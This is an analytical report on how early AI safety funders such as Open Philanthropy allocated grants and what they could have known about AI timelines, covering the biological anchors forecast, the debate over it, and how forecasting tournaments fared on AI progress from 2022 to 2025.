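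In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*, Open Philanthropy argued that a centre led by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. The foundation also forecast a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers. Russell had estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year. The forecast shows that the foundation wanted visible results quickly but did not count on them.

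Yoshua Bengio, who led Mila, told Open Philanthropy that he could productively use another $400,000 a year for safety research. The foundation gave him all of it for four years, and gave two colleagues at McGill University the $200,000 a year they had asked for (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The size of the Mila grant therefore reflects what the professors could use, and is little evidence of how much the foundation would have been willing to give. Some of the foundation's technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan, but the foundation thought disagreement was normal in a new field. It planned to decide in 2020 whether to renew the grant.

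The PhD fellowships were much more selective. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* reports seven fellows from more than 180 applicants, and the 2021 class had four from 397. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists sums about twice as large for the classes in between. The programme didn't stay small for lack of applicants, though it may have lacked suitable ones.

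Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains why the foundation gave much more a year later. An outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed and highly praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Most of the foundation's advisers were still sceptical, but it decided that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other work on AI safety.

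The OpenAI grant was also unusual because the foundation was partly buying influence over a laboratory. Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, said in a 2017 talk that the two organisations had formed an active partnership and would pool their talents and resources. AI Impacts had estimated that OpenAI and Google Brain had only 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, so most of the $30 million can't have been meant to pay for safety research already under way. Whether it was wise to buy influence is a separate question from what the foundation got for its money.

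### Smaller programmes

Some early funding went to small projects. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited researchers to propose projects on making AI "robust and beneficial", and funded 37 of them. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. Many projects lasted three years and cost about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected to pay for a single graduate student.

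Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the grant's results after a year and a half. The institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers, and its grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, but the foundation found it hard to judge whether its money had helped the field grow, which was its main aim. About eight projects had been below the bar for funding before the foundation contributed, and six of those seemed to have gone fairly well. The foundation had also become more worried that some researchers were presenting work they would have done anyway as AI safety.

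The Long-Term Future Fund mostly supported individuals. Its *May 2021* (2021) describes 27 grants worth $1.65 million, compared with $1.4 million in all of 2020. Some went to causes other than AI, such as pandemics. The AI grants included $60,000 for a year of independent research and $35,000 for a researcher to test a specific hypothesis.

The fund also supported doctoral students and academic laboratories, and its managers considered how soon the benefits would arrive. They offered up to $200,000 to a new AI safety laboratory at Cambridge. The manager responsible, Adam Gleave, thought that graduates of such a laboratory would save six months to a year of catching up on safety research. The laboratory could also reach AI researchers outside effective altruism, by recruiting students who knew little about safety and changing how more senior researchers thought. This was perhaps the largest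 benefit, but also one of the less certain. Gleave concluded that the grant "barely" cleared the bar on its short-term effects alone. He was more doubtful about doctoral grants to individuals, because the strongest candidates could usually find money elsewhere, so the fund often just helped them start sooner.

### What Open Philanthropy said about timing

In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He said then that he was fairly confident, but not highly confident, that the most thorough investigation possible would also produce an estimate of 10% or more. He was highly confident only that the estimate would be 1% or more.

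He also gave a more detailed definition of transformative AI, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that transforms the world as much as the industrial revolution did.
- It could do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, or work earning more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
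- It could itself be the main cause of such a transformation, for example as a surveillance system or a weapon.

None of these requires a machine that can do everything a person can, so critics who compare Karnofsky's 10% with later forecasts of AGI are comparing probabilities of different events.

Karnofsky put limited weight on surveys of AI researchers because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were friends of his and fairly early in their careers, and he acknowledged the risk of leaning on them too heavily. Much of his evidence came from conversations that nobody had written down, so an outsider can reconstruct the public evidence for the 10% but not everything that persuaded him.

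In its companion post, Open Philanthropy said that transformative AI was also "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". It argued that the stakes justified the work even if there was only a 10% chance that it would matter within twenty years. The grants it expected to make included support for existing safety organisations, technical research, policy analysis and fellowships. One of its main goals was to get more people thinking about the risks, which it expected to be useful even if the first research projects were not.

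Dewey was more explicit in 2017. He said the foundation increasingly believed it could make the biggest difference if transformative AI came early, so one major criterion for its work was "would this be useful if AGI were developed within the next 20 years". He thought an early arrival was much more likely to go well if people who had spent their careers on AI's risks had already been criticising each other's work for years than if there were few such people.

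Dewey also anticipated the objection that training researchers takes too long. He said field-building would obviously pay off over several decades, but was also among the best ways to prepare experts for short timelines. Doctoral students in machine learning already had many of the necessary skills, so interesting them in the problem was the quickest way to get more safety researchers. He was much less sure about policy. In 2017 the foundation did not know where to find people with the right mix of skills, and he called its grants in that area "scattered and experimental". The foundation made its first CSET grant less than two years later.

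Dewey's talk makes it hard to argue that the foundation never considered that transformative AI might arrive early, but it is weaker evidence about individual grants. In explaining its first grants to CHAI, Mila and CSET, and its 2017 grant to MIRI, the foundation does not apply the twenty-year test or mention any date for transformative AI, although some of the explanations refer readers to the 2016 posts. Staff may have applied the test in private, and internal memos could show whether they did.

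The test was also lenient, because a project that became useful only after eighteen years would pass it but would come too late if AI arrived after ten. A funder that took the early part of the range seriously needed a stricter test for at least some of its grants.

### Counting the same grants twice

Dividing the grants by how soon they could produce useful results helps show whether they suited early AI. *Short-horizon* work produces results within about ten to fifteen years of funding, and *long-horizon* work takes longer. OpenAI's grant is short-horizon because it bought a partnership that started at once. MIRI's grants are better classed as long-horizon, since they supported basic theory and the foundation gave no date by which it might be useful. Classing MIRI this way is a judgement call, and someone who expected results sooner would move about 8% of the money to the short-horizon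 group.

The other four recipients (CSET, CHAI, Mila and the PhD fellows) received money for field-building. Critics usually treat field-building as long-horizon work, but Dewey argued that it served both short and long timelines. The table shows what each view implies.

| | If field-building is long-horizon | If field-building serves both |
|---|---|---|
| Useful only on a short horizon | $30.0m (17%) | $30.0m (17%) |
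| Useful on both | none | $128.7m (74%) |
| Useful only on a long horizon | $143.3m (83%) | $14.6m (8%) |

If field-building counts as long-horizon work, only 17% of the money could have helped had AI arrived early, but the share rises to 92% if field-building serves both short and long horizons. The grants are the same either way, so a critic who calls the portfolio badly matched to the forecast behind it has to show that field-building takes more than fifteen years to pay off.

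A new centre can do some useful work early and more later, so the true share probably lies between the two extremes. If a fraction *f* of the value of field-building arrives within the short horizon, the share of the money that serves early AI is roughly 17% + 74% × *f*. That is about 36% if *f* is a quarter and about 54% if *f* is a half.

Most of the disagreement is about CSET, which received 59% of the money. The share useful for early AI is 76% if CSET serves both horizons but academic field-building does not, and 33% if only academic field-building serves both. The PhD fellowships made up only 4% of these grants, although the doctoral student who finishes too late is a natural example for critics to choose.

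The evidence from the time suggests that CSET could be useful well within fifteen years. It planned to write reports and brief officials from the start, as well as train staff for policy jobs. Open Philanthropy also had a historical example of policy work having a quick effect. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes how two other foundations funded a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart. The researchers presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar shortly before publication, and Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". That same year, Congress voted money to secure the weapons. Those foundations could hire established nuclear experts, whereas CSET had to develop expertise in a newer subject, but this difference would explain a delay of only a few years.

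For academic field-building, the answer depends on what the funder wanted. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2018 would finish in 2023 and could do ten years of research by 2033, which is within the short horizon. If the aim was for that student to become a professor and change what machine learning departments value, fifteen years might not be enough. The foundation wanted CHAI to bring both more safety research soon and a secure place for the subject within the field, but it never said how much of the value it expected from each.

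## Reconstruct what funders could have known at the time

The papers that pointed towards ChatGPT stand out today, so it is easy to overweight them when reconstructing what funders could have known. Three rules help prevent this kind of selection.

1. The evidence must date from before the decision. A 2025 measurement of how fast algorithms improved in 2019 does not count, although a judge can ask whether the funder could have made the measurement itself.
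2. The funder in question must have had access to the evidence, or could have got it at reasonable cost. An internal memo at Open Philanthropy counts for Open Philanthropy, but not for a small fund that could not see it.
3. Nothing that people recall later counts without a record from the time. A recollection can still tell a judge which records to ask for.

Under the second rule, two funders can have different information sets on the same day. David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's forecasting report in April 2020, but the review wasn't added to the public folder until 2022, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Assuming Cotra received the review in 2020, it belongs only in Open Philanthropy's information set for that year.

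The rules also apply to evidence that AI was far off. A judge who collects only the early warnings will make fast progress look more foreseeable than it was.

### Surveys and early results, 2016 to 2018

The most useful survey Karnofsky could find in 2016 was one Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had published in 2014. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among leading AI researchers, the median answer for a 10% chance was 2024 and the mean was 2034. For a 50% chance, the median across all respondents fell between 2040 and 2050.

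Karnofsky's figure of at least 10% by 2036 was therefore no bolder than the survey's results, though it was much bolder than the public statements of some prominent researchers. Andrew Ng had said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, too far off for him to work on productively.

Karnofsky gave the survey little weight because he thought its errors could go either way. People who answer such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their forecasts too early. They may also extrapolate from past progress without allowing for the growth in the field's funding and number of researchers, which would make their forecasts too late.

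He relied more on recent results. In a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a top professional Go player, in four games out of five. Both successes used deep learning, in which a large network of simple units learns from examples. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI. Many people he spoke to assumed instead that each human ability would need its own method, and he accepted that the evidence fitted both views.

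Some of Karnofsky's evidence was private but written down. His three technical advisers and three other early-career researchers were drafting a list of the "core open problems" that AI still had to solve, and he wrote that a longer and more varied list could have led him to a much lower probability. If that draft survives, it is among the best records of what Open Philanthropy knew in 2016, though no other funder could have been expected to have it.

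The next large survey did little to change the picture. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 and published the results in 2017 in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by about 2061. For automating every job, the forecast was about 120 years, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The gap supports Karnofsky's suspicion that people were answering off the cuff.

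Funders had better data on computing power by 2018. In May of that year, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. The research group Epoch AI later found that this figure was too high and that the trend may already have been breaking down when OpenAI published it. The report was still part of what funders could have known in 2018, and relying on it then would have been a reasonable mistake.

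A few people publicly expected disaster much sooner than the surveys implied. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. The bet is public and dated, so it counts as evidence available to funders, but Yudkowsky said at the time that it wasn't very serious. Funders could have learned from it that a well-known figure in the field took such a date seriously enough to joke about it, but it came with no argument they could check.

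### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and they found that its errors fall along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and the computing used all grow. Before paying to train a larger model, a developer could now use the curve to estimate how much better it would predict text, but not which abilities the improvement would bring.

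GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than 100 times as many as its predecessor. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky compared it to a person who spends no more than a second thinking about each word, and estimated that it was slightly smaller than a mouse's brain. Sceptics answered that such systems only imitated patterns and would need fundamentally new ideas to reason. Funders could have taken either view in 2020, but from then on anyone who expected progress to stall had to explain why the trend would end.

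### How the biological anchors model works

Cotra released her forecast, *Draft report on AI timelines*, on 18 September 2020. She warned that many of the inputs were uncertain and asked readers not to share the key charts on social media. Any funder who followed the field could have read the report.

Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a transformative model. The model answers this in four steps.

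**Computing required.** Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 methods. Since nobody had trained such a model, she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered several ways of measuring the computing behind it (the "anchors"). The table uses Epoch AI's summary of the report. For comparison, training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations.

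| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Typical requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | A model that runs on about as much computing as a brain | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
| Genome | As above, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
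| None | All the anchors are far too low | Higher | 10% |

The three neural network versions differ in how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. A model predicting the next word can be judged at once, but one running a research project might have to work for months, so each round of learning would take far more computation. Cotra considered periods from one second to about 32 years and called the length of this period the largest uncertainty in the report.

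These versions also relied on the new scaling law. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision, explains that she had assumed a model's data requirement grows with its number of parameters to the power 0.8. Under that assumption, a model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as much data and 63 times as much computing. Research published in 2022 found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, so the same model needs 100 times as much computing. This correction on its own raises the computing required for a brain-sized model, so not every error in the report made its dates too late.

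The requirement falls over time as researchers find more efficient algorithms. Cotra assumed it would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until it reached a limit.

To estimate how much computing would be affordable, she assumed that its price would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

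For each year, Cotra's model calculates the probability that the required amount of computing had become affordable. The probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Cotra's model estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, not when they would finish training it. She thought it overstated the chances of transformative AI in the next few years, when other obstacles such as regulation could get in the way, and understated them in the long run, because researchers would probably have found a different route by then.

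### How the same model can give 2050 or 2030

A small change in the yearly growth rate can move the crossing point, when the required computing becomes affordable, by many years. The number of years needed is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of required to affordable computing, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in "effective" computing, which counts both more computing and better algorithms. Alexander puts the ratio at about a trillion. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he reports that Cotra's model and its successor had effective computing growing 3.6-fold a year, including a factor of 1.3 from algorithms. Epoch AI later measured 10.7-fold growth, including a factor of 3 from algorithms.

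The table uses the formula with a trillionfold gap in 2020. It leaves out Cotra's limits and her slower growth in spending after 2025, so its dates are earlier than hers.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's growth rates | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve at the main rate published by 2020 | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve at the rate measured later | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
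| All growth at the rates measured later | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

The second row matters most for judging funders without hindsight. Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra used a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at an image test but not at a transformative model that nobody had built, and because such a model might need progress on several problems at once. She added that some readers would find a faster rate more reasonable.

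Taking the published rate at face value would have moved the date forward by about four years, while the rate measured later moves it by about nine. The evidence Cotra cited therefore revealed less than half of this error. Later research revealed the rest by showing that algorithms improve much faster at the frontier of AI than on easy tasks such as the image test.

Other inputs were also open to dispute. Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), changed several at once. He assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that the model would be somewhat smaller than the brain instead of ten times larger, and he cut the combined weight of the evolution and genome anchors from 20% to 4%. His best guess had a median of 2036, and a more aggressive version gave 2032. John Crox's 2025 review put Epoch AI's measurements into the successor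 model and got 2030.

These exercises came too late to show what a funder knew in 2020, but Hobbhahn also found a weakness that could have been spotted without new data. Cotra had entered single values for how fast algorithms improve and computing prices fall, which makes a forecast look more certain than it is. Entering a range for each would have given more weight to very early dates and shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms.

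### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021) rejected the method as well as the inputs. It starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain does about 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. Yudkowsky argues that the computing needed falls as people learn more about building AI, but that nobody can plot how fast they learn or how much computing each advance saves. In his view, biology shows only how much computing evolution needed, using methods quite unlike an engineer's.

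Yudkowsky illustrates this with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people find comparing computation more convincing only because they understand less about how the brain computes. He also points out that people tend to forecast AI about thirty years ahead, as Cotra did.

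Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the method as a way to set limits. He argued that training an enormous model by trial and error is a wasteful route to AI, so by the time someone can afford it, somebody will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. The method therefore gives a rough latest date. This depends on the wasteful route working at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. A latest date is also less useful to a funder worried about early AI, who can infer little about the chance of AI by 2030 from a latest date of around 2050.

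Cotra's model did not have to produce the suspicious thirty-year estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected AI much sooner, commented on *Draft report on AI timelines* that it was the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He also argued that the computing requirement should be substantially lower and might fall faster than Cotra projected. He later recalled adjusting her inputs and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied in 2025 that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people are choosing the inputs to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

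Yudkowsky is right that the model could not settle the date, because its users had to supply the most important numbers. It was more useful for showing which numbers they disagreed about. A funder who took his objection seriously in 2021 should have become less certain, and so given more weight to dates both well before and well after 2050. The funder needed a further argument to favour early dates in particular.

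Yudkowsky argued that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s, and Alexander thinks the argument has aged well. If deep learning would take until the 2050s to pay off, researchers would probably find something better first, and if it paid off sooner, AI would come sooner too. No new approach had replaced deep learning by February 2026, but Yudkowsky was right to favor an earlier date, and his argument relied only on what people knew by 2021.

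Yudkowsky's essay is evidence of what funders could have known only for decisions made after it appeared. It includes conversations set in 1988, 1999 and 2006, but some are imaginary, and he wrote up the others years later. To show that funders ignored the essay's objections in 2018, a critic would have to find those objections in a text from 2018 or earlier.

### What Open Philanthropy's own writings said by the end of 2021

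Open Philanthropy had also published a much slower forecast. Its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors", which set aside the technical details of AI and asked how long comparable technological goals had taken. A simple version of this reasoning treats each year of research as another attempt. Suppose the chance of success was 1 in 300 in 1956, when AI research began. After 64 years without success, the yearly chance has fallen to 1 in 364, and the chance of success in the next 16 years is about 4%. Davidson also considered how growth in researchers and computing would speed up progress. Even so, Epoch AI's review of published forecasts puts his median after 2100.

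Two reports from the same foundation, released about six months apart, thus had median forecasts about fifty years apart. They used different evidence, and a funder had to decide how much weight to give each. The report with the later median excluded GPT-3's results by design, while the one with the earlier median depended on many uncertain inputs and on the assumption that computing power was the main obstacle.

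Karnofsky, who ran the foundation's AI work, gave his own probabilities in 2021 as at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He later quoted them in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* as the best public statement of his views in November 2021. He said he could also sympathise with 40% or 50% for 2036, but not with anything higher or with less than 10%.

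That range is more informative than the headline figure because it shows that the head of the programme regarded a 40% chance of transformative AI within fifteen years as a respectable opinion. He had also written in August 2021 that Cotra's report was "more likely to be too conservative". Some of its technical reviewers agreed, because they expected the most important tasks to need less training than she assumed. Karnofsky nevertheless kept his estimates close to hers, because he preferred to err towards later dates when making such a dramatic claim. That caution helps a writer avoid overclaiming, but a funder deciding how to prepare for early AI needs an estimate without it.

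### Cotra's revision in 2022

Less than two years after releasing her forecast, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%, a threefold increase in the odds. She reported the revision in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Some of her reasons depended on new evidence. Deep learning had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled, and AI had advanced faster on some tests than forecasters expected. We cannot fault a forecast made in 2020 for missing this evidence.

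The first reason she listed was that she had changed her mind about what to forecast. She had been imagining AI that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, but came to think that automating most AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce everything else. She also found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. In the simplified calculation above, correcting that moves the forecast earlier by a little under two years.

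Someone could have made both of these points in 2020 and looked up the price of computing. So a better forecast was possible without hindsight. It is harder to say how much better, because progress after 2020 may have made automated AI research easier to take seriously.

### What insiders may have known

Public writing may understate how seriously some people took the possibility that advanced AI would arrive soon. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers. The hosts reportedly wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

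This account appeared seven years later, without names or documents, so under the third rule it doesn't count yet. An invitation, slides or notes from the day could change that. A judge would then need to know whether anyone at Open Philanthropy heard the talk. The judge would also need to know what probabilities the speakers gave, because people can take a possibility seriously and still think it unlikely.

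There is a better lead from 2021. Davidson's January 2023 report modelled how AI could speed up its own development and moved the median of the biological anchors model from 2053 to 2043. Someone who worked on the report says the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the next year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results. If the file's version history confirms this, the spreadsheet belongs in Open Philanthropy's information set for the end of 2021. Other funders could not have used it unless Davidson had shared it.

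Kokotajlo's short timelines were better documented publicly. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI progress that any funder could have read.

People who can't publish their views can still leave proof of them. Someone in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post suggested publishing a hash, a short code calculated from a text. If the author releases the text years later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

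### The information set at four dates

| Date | Published evidence | Typical expert view | Minority view | Cost of learning more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Deep learning's success with images; AlphaGo | Even chance of human-level AI around 2040–2050 (Müller and Bostrom) | Dangerous AI is perhaps centuries away (Ng) | Six to twelve months or more to overturn the 10% estimate |
| 2018 | Rapid growth in computing for training | Even chance by about 2061 (Grace and colleagues) | Catastrophe by 2030 (Yudkowsky's bet) | About a year of a researcher's time for a rough model of computing |
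| 2020 | Scaling laws; GPT-3; Cotra's draft | No newer large survey; Cotra's median is about 2050 | Well before 2050 (some of Cotra's advisers) | Days to vary Cotra's inputs; months to study algorithms |
| End of 2021 | Davidson's priors; Karnofsky's probabilities; Yudkowsky's essay | Still no newer large survey; Open Philanthropy's reports range from about 2050 to after 2100 | Much sooner than 2050 (Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky) | For Open Philanthropy, a look at Davidson's spreadsheet |

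The costs for 2018 and 2020 are rough estimates. Cotra worked on her report mainly from May 2019 to July 2020, so a similar effort in 2018 would have taken one researcher about a year. That would have cost far less than the $60 million Open Philanthropy awarded to its six main recipients in 2019. But a model built in 2018 could not have used the scaling laws or the 2020 study of algorithms, and might have been too crude to change any grants.

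In 2016, Karnofsky thought his estimate of the chance of early AI was very unlikely to fall below 10% without at least six to twelve months of further investigation. A formal panel of leading researchers might have taken years, if they agreed to join at all. He did not estimate what it would take to find out how far above 10% the probability should be. That question was more useful for choosing grants, because a 12% chance and a 40% chance could justify quite different portfolios.

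The easiest chance to learn more came in 2020. Cotra had released her model's code, so anyone who doubted her figure for algorithms could change it and see how the median moved. A new study of algorithms would have taken more work, but Hernandez and Brown had already shown how to do one by retraining six published models. Funders did not need hindsight to choose that study, because Cotra had said that she spent the least time on algorithms.

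## Test whether the advances of 2022 to 2025 were foreseeable

Forecasts recorded in advance are the best evidence of what was foreseeable, and anyone judging a portfolio can use their dates to tell which ones its funder could have seen.

An advance counts as foreseeable if it deserved a high enough probability beforehand, and how high depends on the decision being judged. Karnofsky treated a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years as enough to make the cause a priority, so 10% is a reasonable threshold for judging his foundation. By that standard, a funder could reasonably have thought the advances of 2022 to 2025 unlikely, provided it gave them about a 10% chance.

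### Forecasts that Open Philanthropy bought

Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that all of these measures had much to do with AI progress. One tracked the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

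The forecasts were only slightly better than guessing. They averaged 0.70 on a scale where treating every possible value as equally likely scores zero. The average for all such questions on Metaculus was 2.17. In a smaller set from late 2019 and early 2020, top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts scored 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. Expertise may have helped, but 11 questions are too few to be sure.

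The commission counts in the foundation's favour because it shows that the foundation looked for evidence. But the evidence it got was poor, and Prieto's scores came too late to serve as a warning to anyone making grants before 2022.

### A contest with four benchmarks

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three technical advisers Karnofsky had relied on in 2016, organised another test in August 2021. His research group asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Participants assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, and more accurate forecasters earned more from a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark.

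| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition maths problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |

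The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. If the intervals are accurate and the four results are independent, two or more misses should happen only about 5% of the time. But these results weren't fully independent, because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. The forecasters may have made one large mistake about language models rather than two separate ones.

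The forecasters had expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, but AI almost reached the 2025 figure in 2022. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising* (Steinhardt, 2022) described this progress as much faster than predicted. It also surprised Steinhardt, who had thought even the 52% forecast was high. AI fell short of the forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, which measured resistance to deliberate tampering and is more closely related to safety than the other three.

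Luck affected the size of the error. The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline, and the previous best was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic about MATH. A single score on a single date is therefore an unreliable test, although in this case the next day's result would have shown that they had badly underestimated the pace of progress.

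### Were the forecasters trying hard enough?

With 60 to 70 participants, prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each deadline. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a range participants could enter on some questions, which may have made their forecasts look more certain than they really were.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his predictions for the contest, thought the interface's limit mattered more for MMLU than for MATH. He gave a 40% chance that a less restrictive interface would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% confident that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile, the score he thought AI had a 5% chance of exceeding.

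Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its good record and interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The group could enter any distribution it liked. The score AI reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a higher score four years later. This forecast avoided the small prizes and clumsy interface, so they can't explain most of the error on MATH.

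### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) and experts in fields such as AI and pandemics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to results AI later achieved.

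| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By the 10% threshold, the experts' average passes easily and the superforecasters' average falls just short. Olympiad gold fails for both groups.

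These forecasters gave low probabilities even though they had more evidence than any funder could have had before 2022. They could read the AI research of early 2022, and some knew about Steinhardt's contest. They were also forecasting about three years ahead, while a funder choosing grants in 2018 would have had to forecast the Olympiad result seven years ahead. A critic who thinks that funder should have expected gold by 2025 needs to explain why people with four more years of evidence still thought it unlikely.

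The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. A funder that assumed all technology moves faster than forecasters expect would have been wrong about both.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters disagreed about the long-term risks, and that four months of argument, with rewards for persuading others, barely changed either group's views. A funder that had convened a similar panel in 2019 might have received two incompatible answers and no good way to choose between them.

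### "Few predicted it" and "it could not be predicted"

Low probabilities in a forecasting tournament show that few participants expected an advance. Evidence for it may still have been available, because forecasters can overlook or misread evidence.

In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. They had failed to take into account that a system had already scored 50.3% by the end of June 2022. Some may have run out of time, since that result appeared shortly before their forecasts were due. Still, anyone who checked the latest results would have seen that 55% was far too low for an upper limit, so this part of their error was avoidable.

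Hypermind's forecasters made a similar mistake about MMLU that summer. Their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, which proved much too low. Steinhardt pointed out that combining two published methods would give about 74.2%, so the forecast left almost no room for new methods. He made this criticism before the result was known, so hindsight can't explain it.

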